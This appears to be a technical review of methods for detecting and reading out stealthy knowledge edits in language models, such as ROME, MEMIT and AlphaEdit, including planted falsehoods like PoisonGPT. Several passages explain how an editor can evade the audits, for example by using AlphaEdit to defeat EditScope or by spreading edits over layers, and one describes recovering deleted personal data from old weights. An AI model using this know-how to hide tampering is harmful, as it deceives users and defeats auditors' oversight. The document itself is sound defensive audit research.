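| CounterFact, Llama | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.51 / 0.81 / 0.94 | 0.32 / 0.61 / 0.74 |
| CounterFact, Qwen | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.64 / 0.81 |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.32 / 0.61 / 0.83 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.62 |
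| zsRE, Llama | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.07 / 0.21 / 0.42 |
| zsRE, Qwen | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.08 / 0.29 / 0.55 | 0.25 / 0.53 / 0.65 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the lower prompt recall on zsRE to the more complex syntax of its questions.

The last two rows probably contain a mistake. Qwen's original answers rank first three times as often as its true prompts, while Llama shows the reverse. Wrong prompts that happen to lead to the right answer seem unlikely to explain so large a difference. Swapping the two models' answer figures would make them consistent with the prompt figures.

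Even on CounterFact, KSTER recovers fewer original answers than prompts. One likely reason is that the original models don't give the correct answer for every fact in the data set. For an auditor who wants to restore the model's earlier behaviour, the score overstates the failure in such cases, because the repair should bring back the original model's answer, whether or not it is correct.

Comparing the two models' entropies mainly increases how often the true prompt ranks first. A naive method that picks the prompt with the lowest entropy in the suspect model alone ranked the true prompt first in 31 to 37% of CounterFact cases, compared with 47 to 51% for KSTER. The rates at which the two methods ranked it in the top twenty differed by at most three percentage points. An auditor who knew the subject could therefore shortlist candidate prompts nearly as well without the original model.

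Sun and colleagues also report the semantic similarity between the true prompt and the top five candidates, and describe the scores of 0.78 to 0.88 as evidence of robust recovery. The naive method scores 0.75 to 0.87, so this measure barely distinguishes a better ranking from a worse one.

### Two ways the prompt search fails

For Llama on CounterFact, most true prompts rank near the top, and the failures form two groups. In the group with ranks from 6 to about 100, the edit has spread to related prompts. For example, the true prompt ranked 17th for an edit about where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created. The model seems to have treated the band as something with a location, like a company, and its confidence rose on prompts such as "The headquarters of {} is in {}". An auditor could still learn a lot from this list, because the top prompts concern the right kind of fact.

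The other group, at ranks from 700 to 1,000, is a more serious problem. Sun and colleagues call these confused edits. The intended change conflicts with the statistics in C, so the edited object becomes more probable but the model never becomes confident in it. Its entropy rises, the score turns negative, and the true prompt falls towards the bottom of the list. An auditor who reads only the first twenty prompts will miss it. Inspecting the prompts with the largest entropy increases as well might help, although Sun and colleagues do not test this.

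### Larger candidate lists and a poor estimate of C

A pool of 2,000 subjects is small compared with the number of things somebody might edit, so Sun and colleagues enlarged it with names from the film database IMDb. With ten million candidates, subject recall for MEMIT batches of 100 fell by at most three percentage points, to between 0.93 and 0.97. This is impressive, but the added names were probably easier to rule out than the size of the pool suggests, because CounterFact also contains places, companies and products, and a list of people's names adds few similar alternatives to those.

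The prompt search is more sensitive to the size of the pool. When Sun and colleagues added 9,000 prompts written by Gemini 3.1 Pro to the original 1,000, the share of true prompts among the first twenty fell by one or two percentage points on CounterFact. On zsRE it fell by three points for GPT-J, four for Llama and eleven for Qwen (from 0.63 to 0.52), which contradicts the paper's summary that the decline never exceeds 2%.

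Subject recall from the combined weight difference also stayed high, between 0.94 and 1.00, after two to ten successive rounds of 100 edits. However, high recall is easier to reach by chance after many rounds. If the pool still held about 2,000 subjects, ten rounds would have edited half of them, and guessing would give a recall of 0.5.

An auditor usually has to estimate C, because editors don't publish theirs, but can do so with the original model and some public text. Sun and colleagues normally used 100,000 Wikipedia samples, but on Llama the results for MEMIT levelled off at 100 samples, whether the text came from Wikipedia, WikiText or the Pile. For AlphaEdit, ten samples were enough.

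The toy example suggests why a rough estimate of C can be good enough. If the auditor believes that the first entry of C is 2 when it is really 4, the true subject scores 0.95 and the other candidate 0.89. The margin is much smaller, but the true subject still ranks first. Multiplying all of C by a constant has no effect on the scores, because it changes the length of the rows but not their direction.

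Sun and colleagues also prove that the ranking survives any error ΔC in the estimate as long as

‖ΔC‖ < sin(δ/2) / ‖C⁻¹V‖,

where δ is the smallest difference in angle to the span between an edited subject and any other candidate, and the double bars denote the largest singular value. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Doubling C violates it, for example, although doubling leaves the ranking unchanged.

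### What the auditor must already have

The most obvious requirement is access to the original model. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption strong and often unrealistic, especially when a developer edits a model to comply with a legal request to erase personal data. The developer then has good reason to withdraw the earlier version. The objection is weaker for a tampered copy of a public model, because the original usually stays online and the person who edited the copy can't remove it.

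KSTER also assumes that the auditor knows the editing method and its settings. In practice, the pattern of changed matrices narrows down the possibilities, and an auditor could run both the ROME/MEMIT version and the AlphaEdit version. It is less clear how KSTER performs when the weight difference also contains other changes. In a case like the news summariser, fine-tuning would add its own directions to the span. Sun and colleagues test only differences that come entirely from editing.

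The hardest requirement to meet seems to be that the candidate pool contains the true fact, which every experiment ensured by design. If the true subject is missing, KSTER still returns N names, because it ranks candidates and has no threshold for rejecting all of them. It would also return names for a low-rank difference that comes from harmless LoRA training. A high ranking therefore doesn't prove that someone edited a fact, and the auditor has to confirm the edit by comparing the two models' answers.

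Even a long list of names may not be enough. The subject of the PoisonGPT edit, "first man who landed on the moon", would not appear in a database of people. An auditor would also have to include descriptions, and there are many ways to describe the same person. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on predefined pools and suggest that future methods might use gradients to search without them.

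### A privacy attack and an audit tool

Sun and colleagues present KSTER mainly as an attack on privacy. Suppose a developer releases a model, discovers that it has memorised Alice's phone number, and publishes an edited version that no longer reveals it. Anyone who kept the first version still has the number in its weights but doesn't know to look for it. By comparing the two versions, they can recover Alice's name and the prompt about her phone number, then use that prompt to get the number from the old model.

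According to the paper's impact statement, regulators and independent organisations could also use this procedure to check whether a publisher's edits match its stated corrections, plant backdoors or conceal bias. The paper recommends that policymakers and platforms consider making auditability a standard requirement for edits.

The experiments are somewhat closer to an audit than to an attack. They use public benchmark facts, and the false statements in CounterFact resemble what a malicious editor would plant. None of the tests involves real personal data, and a phone number is harder to extract than a one-word answer because the old model must produce every digit correctly. However, an attacker who is interested in a few people has an easier search, starting from a short list of names and the usual kinds of private information, while an auditor has to consider any fact that somebody might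 want to change. Sun and colleagues also show that an editor can obscure the subject signal, though this somewhat degrades the model, so a search that finds nothing does not rule out a malicious edit by the publisher.

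## Finding an edited layer without the original weights

Without the original weights, an auditor can't isolate an edit by subtraction. The auditor has only the edited matrix, W + r aᵀ, and the model's other layers, which a ROME edit doesn't change, and has to judge whether the matrix contains something that ordinary training would not have put there. The published tests for detecting such edits work much better on the older GPT models than on Llama 3.

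### An edit added to pure noise

Random-matrix theory gives an exact answer for an idealised case in which the original matrix W is pure noise. Suppose W has n rows and m columns, with n no larger than m, and its entries are independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/m. Let c = n/m. If W is large, its singular values fill the range from 1 − √c to 1 + √c, known as the bulk.

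Now add an edit of strength θ, where θ is the length of r times the length of a. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices*, prove that the largest singular value of the sum approaches

√((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)) / θ if θ > c^(1/4), and 1 + √c otherwise.

An edit weaker than c^(1/4) therefore leaves the largest singular value where it was, at the edge of the bulk. The MLP output matrix of GPT2-XL has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so c = 0.25. GPT-J's has the same proportions. For both matrices, the bulk runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and the threshold is 0.71.

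Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also give formulas for how closely the top singular vectors match the directions of the edit. The table shows the results for c = 0.25.

| Edit strength θ | Largest singular value | Cosine between u₁ and r | Cosine between v₁ and a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 3.21 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

An edit of strength 1 is barely visible, and the top component matches it poorly. The match is worse on the key side, which an auditor would need for a search like KSTER's.

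For a real matrix, these numbers must be multiplied by √m and by the typical size of a weight. In the earlier example of a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix with weights of about 0.02, the factor is 2.56, so the bulk ends at 3.84 and the threshold is 1.81. An edit of strength 2.5 was more than 300 times as large as the rounding errors in the weight difference, but it would raise the largest singular value of the edited matrix only from 3.84 to about 4.02.

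### Why trained weights are a harder case

The theorem also covers other kinds of random matrix, but it assumes that no singular value of the original lies outside the bulk and that the edit's directions are random relative to the matrix. Trained weights violate the first assumption. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) decomposed 868 matrices from four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. In the unedited attention output matrices of OLMo-2-7B, the largest singular value was 3.7 times the edge of the bulk. A singular value outside the bulk is therefore not evidence of tampering.

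Counting the large singular values doesn't help either. Adding a rank-one matrix can move each singular value no further than its old neighbours:

σᵢ₊₁(W) ≤ σᵢ(W + ΔW) ≤ σᵢ₋₁(W).

A rank-one edit therefore changes the number of singular values above any given level by at most one. If twelve lie above the bulk, the auditor can't tell whether training produced all twelve or produced eleven and an edit added the twelfth.

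The second assumption probably fails too, because a fact's key and residual are related to what the matrix already stores. An edit that overlaps with an existing component mixes with it. Suppose the original matrix is [5 0; 0 0], which has one component of size 5 along (1, 0), and the edit adds another of size 5 along (0.6, 0.8). Their sum is [6.8 2.4; 2.4 3.2], which has singular values of 8 and 2. Its top direction is halfway between the two original directions, with a cosine of 0.89 to each, and its second direction has a cosine of 0.45 to the edit. Neither of the sum's components is the edit, and removing the larger one would also remove most of the legitimate association.

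Xie and Alanwar adapt the theorem to trained matrices by using their measured singular values. A randomly oriented addition of strength θ produces a new singular value at z, above all the existing ones, if

φ(z) · [c φ(z) + (1 − c)/z] = 1/θ²,

where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over the original singular values. The smallest θ that satisfies this is the threshold. There is one complication: φ is infinite at the largest singular value, so a calculation at exactly that point always gives a threshold of zero. Xie and Alanwar calculate it slightly above that point instead. Moving the point from 0.01% to 3% above the largest singular value changed the threshold of a typical matrix by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4.

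They tested the prediction on 18 LoRA adapters, scaling each up and down until a new direction appeared among a matrix's ten largest components. The predicted strength was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of cases. Assigning every matrix the median measured strength for its adapter did about as well, at 83%, but requires measuring the strengths first. The formula was better at identifying which matrices contained a new direction at the adapter's normal strength. New directions tended to appear at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted, because trained adapters are not randomly oriented.

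Xie and Alanwar did not test fact edits, so the formula is at best a rough guide for ROME. It may be more useful to an attacker, who has the original weights and can calculate in advance how strong an edit can be before it stands out. The attacker could then discard edits that are too strong or spread the change over several layers, as MEMIT does.

### Where ROME edits end up

In *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits*, an earlier version of their tracing paper, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how visible real edits are. They edited facts from ten CounterFact relations, decomposed each edited matrix and compared its 15 largest components with the true update. Their score is the largest cosine between a row of the component and a row of the update. Their rows are columns in this report's notation, so the score compares uᵢ with r and leaves out the key side. The table gives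 the mean and standard deviation for the first four components.

| Model | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.07 ± 0.06 |
| GPT-J | 0.77 ± 0.21 | 0.45 ± 0.22 | 0.06 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 ± 0.24 | 0.37 ± 0.35 | 0.25 ± 0.24 | 0.29 ± 0.25 |

In GPT2-XL, the largest component is almost always the edit, at least on the output side. In GPT-J, the edit is usually divided between the first two components, much as in the example with singular values 8 and 2. In Llama 3, the edit is spread over several components.

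The components uᵢ are orthogonal, so each squared cosine is the share of the residual r's squared length that lies along that component. The reported means and standard deviations imply that the first component accounts for about 97% of this squared length in GPT2-XL, and the first two for about 89% in GPT-J. In Llama 3, the first four account for about 62% and the first fifteen for about 78%.

The standard deviations for Llama 3 are about as large as the means. This suggests that one or two components dominate for many edits but that their position in the list varies, since the standard deviations would be much smaller if every edit were spread in the same way. AlphaEdit's edits are probably even harder to find among the largest components because, according to Youssef and colleagues, its projection makes them less pronounced.

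These measurements don't amount to a detection test, because calculating the cosine requires the true update, which the auditor doesn't have. Even for GPT2-XL, where an edit would be the top component, the auditor can't infer an edit from the presence of a top component, since every matrix has one. A largest singular value far above those of the neighbouring layers would be suspicious, but Youssef and colleagues do not report how often edits produce one.

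### Large components from ordinary fine-tuning

Innocent fine-tuning can also add large components. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for intruder dimensions, which are singular vectors of the tuned matrix that have low cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original. In versions of Llama 2 7B trained on code or mathematics, LoRA adapters with ranks up to at least 256 produced intruders among the ten largest components. Full fine-tuning almost never did, because it mostly made small changes to existing components. An adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics also produced none.

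The share of adapted matrices that contain an intruder varies a lot between models. In Xie and Alanwar's rank-256 adapters at normal strength, it was 91% in Mistral 7B, 8 to 17% in the Qwen and Llama models, and zero in OLMo-2.

A spectral test would therefore flag some merged LoRA adapters as edits. When nearly every layer has a new component, as in the Mistral adapter, the pattern suggests fine-tuning. The Qwen and Llama adapters are harder to distinguish from edits because they affect so few matrices that one MLP output matrix might stand out from its neighbours just as an edited one would. The auditor also can't confirm that a component is an intruder without the singular vectors of the original weights.

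Full fine-tuning interferes less with detection. Xie and Alanwar report that it spreads its changes so thinly that they stay far below the threshold in every layer. If the publisher of the tampered news summariser had trained all the weights, the training would probably have caused few false alarms and left a strong edit visible.

### Measuring whether the columns point the same way

Youssef and colleagues propose another test, which doesn't need a decomposition. It measures the similarity between the columns of W, which are the rows of their matrix. Each column corresponds to one key coordinate. The edit adds aⱼ r to column j, so every column changes by a multiple of the same vector r.

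The score is the average cosine over all pairs of different columns,

pcs(W) = (1 / (m² − m)) Σ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j,

where m is the number of columns and pcs stands for pairwise cosine similarity. GPT-J has 16,384 columns and thus about 134 million pairs, but there is a shortcut. If s is the sum of all columns after scaling each to length one, the score equals (‖s‖² − m) / (m² − m).

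Whether an edit raises the score depends on whether most entries of a have the same sign. For example, the columns of [1 0; 0 1] are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. An edit with r = (1, 1) and a = (1, 1) changes the columns to (2, 1) and (1, 2), which raises the cosine to 0.8. With a = (1, −1), the columns become (2, 1) and (−1, 0), and the cosine falls to −0.89.

Youssef and colleagues found that more than 80% of an edit's columns point the same way in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, but only about half do in Llama 3. This share affects the average cosine similarity between columns of the edited matrix. Suppose that each column, scaled to length one, has a component of size t along the edit's direction r, positive for a share p of the columns and negative for the rest. If the columns were otherwise unrelated, their average cosine similarity would be roughly (2p − 1)²t². For t = 0.2, this gives 0.0144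 when p is 80% and zero when p is 50%, although the edit is equally strong in both cases.

The measured scores are consistent with this. Youssef and colleagues made 100 successful edits for each of 31 CounterFact relations. The unedited matrix of GPT2-XL scored 0.000091, while the average for edited matrices ranged from 0.0055 to 0.0179 across relations. Edits about twin cities had the highest average, and the researchers report an increase of more than 175 times for them. The change is small in absolute terms, since typical columns are still almost at right angles at a cosine of 0.0179. It stands out only because the original score is so close to zero.

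For GPT-J, Youssef and colleagues highlight a more than 25-fold increase in the score for edits about what something is named after. This figure is probably misleading, because the average score for that relation is 0.0053 but the standard deviation is 0.0255, almost five times as large. One edit scoring about 0.26 among 99 ordinary ones would produce both numbers, and the ordinary edits would then average about 0.0028, or 14 times the unedited score. The effect is still real, since the lowest average for any relation in GPT-J is more than eight times the unedited score.

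The test fails in Llama 3, where the edited matrices score between −0.0000003 and −0.0000005 on average and the unedited one also scores close to zero. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to the balanced signs. The balance may come from the model's design. The GPT models calculate a key with a function whose output never falls below about −0.17. Llama multiplies two intermediate vectors to get its keys, so they can have large values of either sign. Mistral and Qwen models share this design, so if the explanation is right, the test would fail on many of the open models people now download.

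Squaring the cosines would stop opposite directions from cancelling out. But the sum of squared cosines depends only on the singular values of the matrix after scaling its columns to length one, so large legitimate components would probably cause the same problem as in the spectral approach.

Auditors also need to check how a file stores the matrix. Hugging Face's GPT-2 files have one row per key coordinate, while its GPT-J and Llama files have one row per output coordinate. Running the test along the wrong axis would measure whether the entries of r share a sign, which the published results don't cover.

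### Removing components and comparing outputs

The instability test examines the model's behaviour, and it is the only one of these tests that separates edited from unedited weights in Llama 3, at least on average. Youssef and colleagues replace a matrix with its bottom-rank approximations for k = 0 to 15, which gives 16 versions of the model. Each version continues the same 100 Wikipedia passages from the WikiText-103 dataset by five tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. The score for each passage is the number of different continuations among the 16. The passages need not relate to the edited fact.

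In GPT-J, passages had an average of 1.37 continuations with the unedited matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. In Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. Every passage has at least one continuation, so it is fairer to compare only those beyond the first. Their average rises almost fourfold in GPT-J, from 0.37 to 1.46, and slightly more than doubles in Llama 3, from 0.36 to 0.84.

Youssef and colleagues suggest that the edited weights react more strongly because they are artificially modified and the edited fact is more prominent than others. This doesn't fully explain why unrelated text would change. ROME's update barely affects unrelated keys, so removing only that update should barely affect them either. The edit may have mixed with legitimate components, so that removing it also removes parts of the matrix that ordinary text uses.

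The test takes little enough compute to run on every layer. For GPT-J's 28 layers, it would require 44,800 continuations of five tokens each. The bigger problem is that Youssef and colleagues compare edited weights with the original ones, while an auditor would have to compare a layer with other layers. Some layers may be naturally more sensitive to losing their largest components, and an auditor could mistake such a layer for an edited one.

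### Turning a score into a decision

Youssef and colleagues state in the abstract of the paper's ICLR 2026 version that their reversal method can also distinguish edited from unedited weights, and on average it does. But they give no decision threshold or false-positive rate for either the row-similarity test or the instability test. They also don't try either test on ordinary fine-tuned models, so it is unknown how often such models would be wrongly flagged as edited.

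Averages can differ clearly while individual cases overlap. In GPT2-XL, the edits about twin cities have the highest average row similarity, at 0.0179, but their standard deviation is nearly as large, at 0.0165. The spread may come mostly from a few very high scores. If so, a low threshold would still catch nearly all edits, but the summary figures aren't enough to confirm this. Averaging the instability score over 100 passages makes it more stable for one model, but an auditor also needs to know how much it varies between models.

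False positives also add up, because the auditor has to test many layers. If a test wrongly flags 1% of unedited layers, and errors in different layers are independent, it will flag at least one layer in 28% of unedited 32-layer models. If only one in a thousand downloaded models contains an edit, nearly all flagged models will be unedited.

An auditor could set a threshold independently. The suspect model's configuration file usually gives its architecture, so the auditor can collect other models of the same type, including LoRA and full fine-tunes, and score all their layers. The auditor could then plant ROME edits in some of these models to measure how many a given threshold detects. The collection might include models that were already edited, but if these are rare, they would hardly affect the threshold. The auditor would need to repeat this for each architecture, because the scores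 for GPT-J and Llama 3 differ so much.

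## Reading the edited answer from the weights with a trained decoder

Once an auditor suspects a particular layer, they need to find out which answer the edit inserted. Youssef and colleagues do this with EditScope, which retrains a small part of the model until it outputs that answer without a prompt about the fact. EditScope can output any token in the model's vocabulary, so it doesn't need a list of candidates, unlike KSTER, which recovers subjects from a weight difference. It works very well on ROME edits, but training it seems to require the original matrix, which the auditor is assumed not to have.

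### How EditScope works

Normally a model's weights stay fixed and the prompt changes. EditScope keeps the prompt fixed and changes one of the matrices:

1. Add five new tokens to the model's vocabulary and give them random vectors. This meaningless sequence stands in for the unknown prompt and stays the same throughout.
2. Take an edited matrix whose edited object is known, and put it into the model in place of the original matrix.
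3. Run the model on the five tokens and note the probability q that it gives to the edited object. The loss is −log q, which is 0.69 if q is 0.5 and 0.01 if q is 0.99.
4. Adjust the weights of one chosen layer to reduce the loss, then repeat with the next edited matrix.

After training, the auditor inserts the suspect matrix, runs the model on the same five tokens and reads its output. If the chosen layer contains the edited matrix, training changes only that layer's attention weights and its other MLP weights.

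Youssef and colleagues trained on 600 edited matrices, 30 from each of 20 CounterFact relations, and used another 100 to decide when to stop training. They tested the result on 300 new matrices from the same relations and 330 from 11 relations not seen in training. Each matrix contained one successful edit. Training made at most 100 passes through the 600 matrices, or 60,000 runs of five tokens each, which is little by language-model standards. They chose five tokens arbitrarily and left the effect of other lengths to future work.

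### Accuracy on ROME edits

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model output the correct edited object, averaged over five random seeds. r-ROME is an improved variant of ROME. In all runs, the trained layer was the edited one.

| Model | ROME, same relations | ROME, unseen relations | r-ROME, same relations | r-ROME, unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
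| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

The Llama 3 result is the most useful for an auditor. The decoder still recovers the edited answer for more than 90% of ROME edits in this model, even though the edit is spread over several singular components and the column-similarity test fails.

The accuracy on unseen relations is not conclusive evidence that the decoder can recover unseen objects, because different relations can share objects. Many CounterFact relations have the same kinds of answer, such as cities, countries and languages. In the paper's examples, Tamil is the edited object for both the original language of a film and the official language of a territory, and Sweden also appears under two relations. A decoder could have learned to output "Sweden" from one relation and then succeeded on the other.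 Accuracy on objects that never occurred in training would settle the question, but Youssef and colleagues do not report it separately.

They repeated the experiment on edits they made from Yago, a knowledge base with more varied relations, such as the founder of a hotel chain or the river another river flows into. Accuracy fell slightly, which they attribute to Yago's longer objects. This result makes it less likely that the method depends on CounterFact's small set of answers.

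Every figure also depends on the auditor knowing the edited layer and the editing method. The paper reports no test of a decoder on edits from a different layer or method than those it was trained on. An auditor who had narrowed the search to ten layers might have to train ten decoders.

EditScope also doesn't show whether a matrix contains an edit. Its training set has no unedited matrices and no label for "no edit", so it will output some token for any matrix. That token's probability might be lower for an unedited matrix, but the paper doesn't examine this.

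### Why the trained layer should not come after the edit

Before settling on the edited layer, Youssef and colleagues trained different layers, one at a time, on ROME edits in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. On CounterFact, training the edited layer or an earlier one gave about 99% accuracy for the GPT models and more than 97% for Llama 3. Training later layers gave lower accuracy the further they were from the edit. They explain that training an early layer lets the model adapt its representation of the five tokens to extract the edited object.

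The ROME formula suggests how this might work. Let x be the vector that enters the edited matrix when the model processes one of the five tokens. The edit adds r(aᵀx) to the matrix's output, so if aᵀx is close to zero, a later layer receives almost no signal from the edit. Training the edited layer or an earlier one can change x.

In the toy case, the edit turned [3 0; 0 1] into [3 0; 0 −9]. With x = (1, 0), both matrices return (3, 0), so nobody could infer the edit from that output. If training moves x to (0.5, 0.5), the original matrix returns (1.5, 0.5) and the edited one returns (1.5, −4.5). These outputs differ by half of r, which points towards Rome.

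From there, the later layers can probably do most of the decoding without retraining, because the editor chose r to make them produce the edited object. This would explain why the decoder copes with unseen relations, since it would only have to find an input that most edits respond to, rather than learn which matrix goes with which word.

One input works for hundreds of edits with different subjects, perhaps because the subjects' keys have enough in common. The GPT models fit this explanation, since most of an edit's columns point the same way, but in Llama 3 they don't and the decoder still works. The paper doesn't measure aᵀx, so the explanation is a conjecture.

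Youssef and colleagues attribute the high accuracy mainly to overfitting, meaning that the edited object has an excessively high probability after the edit. Even a meaningless prompt would then easily elicit that object.

### Predicting the relation

In a separate experiment, Youssef and colleagues tried to recover the relation. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of examples varies most, to reduce each edited matrix from millions of numbers to 50. A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, then predicted the relation from those 50 numbers. They fitted the components on at most 100 edited matrices, trained the classifier on 50 matrices per relation and tested it on 50 others. They repeated this five times with randomly chosen relations. The table gives the average accuracy on CounterFact in percent.

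| Number of relations | Random baseline | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 92.4 |
| 5 | 19.6 | 90.3 | 92.2 | 78.6 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 56.7 |
| 30 | 3.6 | 64.9 | 57.2 | 26.6 |

With thirty relations, the classifier's prediction for Llama 3 is wrong almost three times out of four, though it is right about seven times as often as the baseline. Youssef and colleagues suggest that auditors focus on the relations they suspect an attacker would target. This raises accuracy only if those relations include the true one, because the classifier always picks one from its list.

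The classifier did better on Yago. With fifteen relations, it reached 92% for GPT2-XL, 84% for GPT-J and 74% for Llama 3, compared with 76%, 73% and 44% on CounterFact. One likely reason is that CounterFact has several easily confused relations, such as where somebody was born, worked and died. An edit that inserts Paris could belong to any of these, whereas few Yago relations have interchangeable answers.

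If so, the classifier may partly be recognising the type of object. It would then add less to EditScope than its accuracy suggests, because an auditor who has decoded "Paris" already knows the relation involves a place. The paper proposes combining the two predictions to reconstruct the edited fact, but doesn't report how often both are right for the same edit.

The auditor would still not know the subject. For the PoisonGPT edit, the object Yuri Gagarin would be a strong hint by itself, since somebody might falsely insert his name into only a few well-known facts about space flight. But if the auditor had only "Paris" and "place of birth", the subject could be any person the model has information about.

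### Edits the decoder cannot read

Youssef and colleagues also tried EditScope on MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which each change several matrices at once. MEND trains an auxiliary network to convert the gradient for a new fact into a weight update. It changes six matrices, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed five each in these experiments. The decoder received all the edited matrices together, and training changed only the layer just before them. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

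| Method and model | Same relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The paper suggests that better training settings might improve the decoder's accuracy for MEMIT on Mistral. It reports no ROME results for Mistral, so the low accuracy could be due to the model, the editing method or the settings. A decoder that is right two times out of three would still be somewhat useful to an auditor, who could check its output against other evidence.

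The decoder fails completely on AlphaEdit edits. The failure comes from the editing method, because the decoder read 99% of ROME edits in GPT2-XL and 96% in Llama 3. An attacker could hide a planted answer from EditScope simply by using AlphaEdit, whose code is also freely available.

Youssef and colleagues attribute the failure to the way AlphaEdit avoids overfitting, which leaves the edited object less strongly present in the model than after ROME or MEMIT. They don't test this explanation directly, but their reversal experiments offer some indirect support, because AlphaEdit's changes are not concentrated in the largest singular components. However, an edit can make a small change to the weights and still make the model very confident of the new answer. A direct test would compare how probable the edited object becomes under each method, then check whether the decoder also fails on ROME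 edits with equally modest probabilities.

Another possible explanation is AlphaEdit's projection, which keeps the edit from changing the output for the keys of preserved knowledge. If the five tokens produce a key similar to those of ordinary text, the edit adds almost nothing to the output. Training would have to move x into directions that ordinary text hardly uses, and adjusting a single layer may not achieve that. If so, the decoder would fail even on AlphaEdit edits that make the model very confident. Both explanations could be true, and the published results don't distinguish between them.

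### The original matrix behind the training edits

In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, Youssef and colleagues write that their method infers the edited object "solely based on the modified weights". In their formal problem statement, the method likewise has no access to the original version of the edited matrix.

This describes the input to a finished decoder, but training requires more. According to the paper, the researchers edit a model with facts from the data set and use the resulting matrices for both training and testing. Each matrix then has the form W + rᵢaᵢᵀ, with a different edit but the same original W. An auditor following this procedure needs W to make the 600 training edits, but could also subtract W from the suspect matrix to obtain r aᵀ, up to rounding errors.

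The relation classifier has the same dependence. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of the examples. The average of many edited matrices is W plus the average edit, so subtracting it cancels W and leaves only each edit's difference from the average edit. The classifier therefore works on something close to the weight difference, even though its input is the full edited matrix.

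These results show that a decoder can read the edited object from a matrix once it has learned what the rest of the matrix looks like, but not that an auditor who has never had access to the original could build such a decoder.

### When a decoder would still help

An auditor who has both sets of weights might still want a decoder, because subtracting the weights doesn't identify the edited fact and KSTER works only if the true subject is on its list. Decoding the object first would narrow the search for the subject. The published experiments fit this case well if the suspect model differs from the original only by the edit.

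The auditor might get the same information more easily by running the original model on neutral text, adding multiples of the recovered r to the output of the edited layer, and checking which word becomes more probable. This needs no training edits, but the decomposition doesn't determine the sign of r, so the auditor would have to try both. The paper doesn't compare EditScope with this or any other baseline, so it is unclear how much the training adds.

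A decoder could also help auditors who didn't train it. Suppose a developer keeps its original weights private, and a partner with a copy publishes a modified version. The developer could train a decoder and give it to outside auditors without sharing the original matrix. This matches the tested conditions if the edit is in the expected layer and was made with the expected method. But the developer could also compute the difference between the two sets of weights itself and publish the result, so the decoder is useful mainly to auditors who don't want to rely on the developer's word.

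Subtracting W from the tampered news summariser's matrix leaves the edit mixed with F, the change from fine-tuning. A decoder trained on edits to the base model might still identify the edited object, particularly if F is small in the directions the decoder uses. It might also fail, because none of its training matrices contained anything like F. A simple test would be to fine-tune a model, edit it, and give the edited matrix to a decoder trained on the base model. Youssef and colleagues tested only matrices from models without further fine-tuning.

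The hardest case is the one in the problem statement, where nobody but the publisher has a copy of the original. The auditor could make the training edits on the suspect model, but every training matrix would then contain the hidden edit as well as a new one, and the hidden edit's object would almost never be the correct output. Training would probably teach the decoder to ignore the hidden edit. Training on a closely related public model would avoid this problem, but the decoder would then have to work on a matrix whose original it was not trained on. The paper tests neither approach.

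## Testing whether a particular answer comes from an edit

An auditor can also test whether a single answer, such as a surprising claim about a moon landing, came from training or from an edit. The test doesn't need the original weights or the location of the edit. It detects most ROME edits in two older GPT models, but it raises too many false alarms to be used for checking all of a model's answers.

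### How the classifier works

In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef and colleagues give the suspect model a prompt such as "The city where the Eiffel Tower is located is" and train a classifier to label the resulting fact as edited or unedited. The classifier uses two sets of features, both from the same run of the model:

- **The hidden state** is the vector for the prompt's last token after the model's final layer, where information about the subject and the relation comes together.
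- **The output probabilities** are the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They show how the model spreads its confidence, but not which words it considers.

The classifier is AdaBoost, which trains a series of small decision trees. Each tree gives more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong, and the trees then vote on the label.

Youssef and colleagues edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, which is related to MEND and combines the updates for many facts by least squares. For each model and method, they edited 1,000 facts from CounterFact and 1,000 from zsRE. They made the ROME and MEND edits one at a time, and the MEMIT and MALMEN edits all at once.

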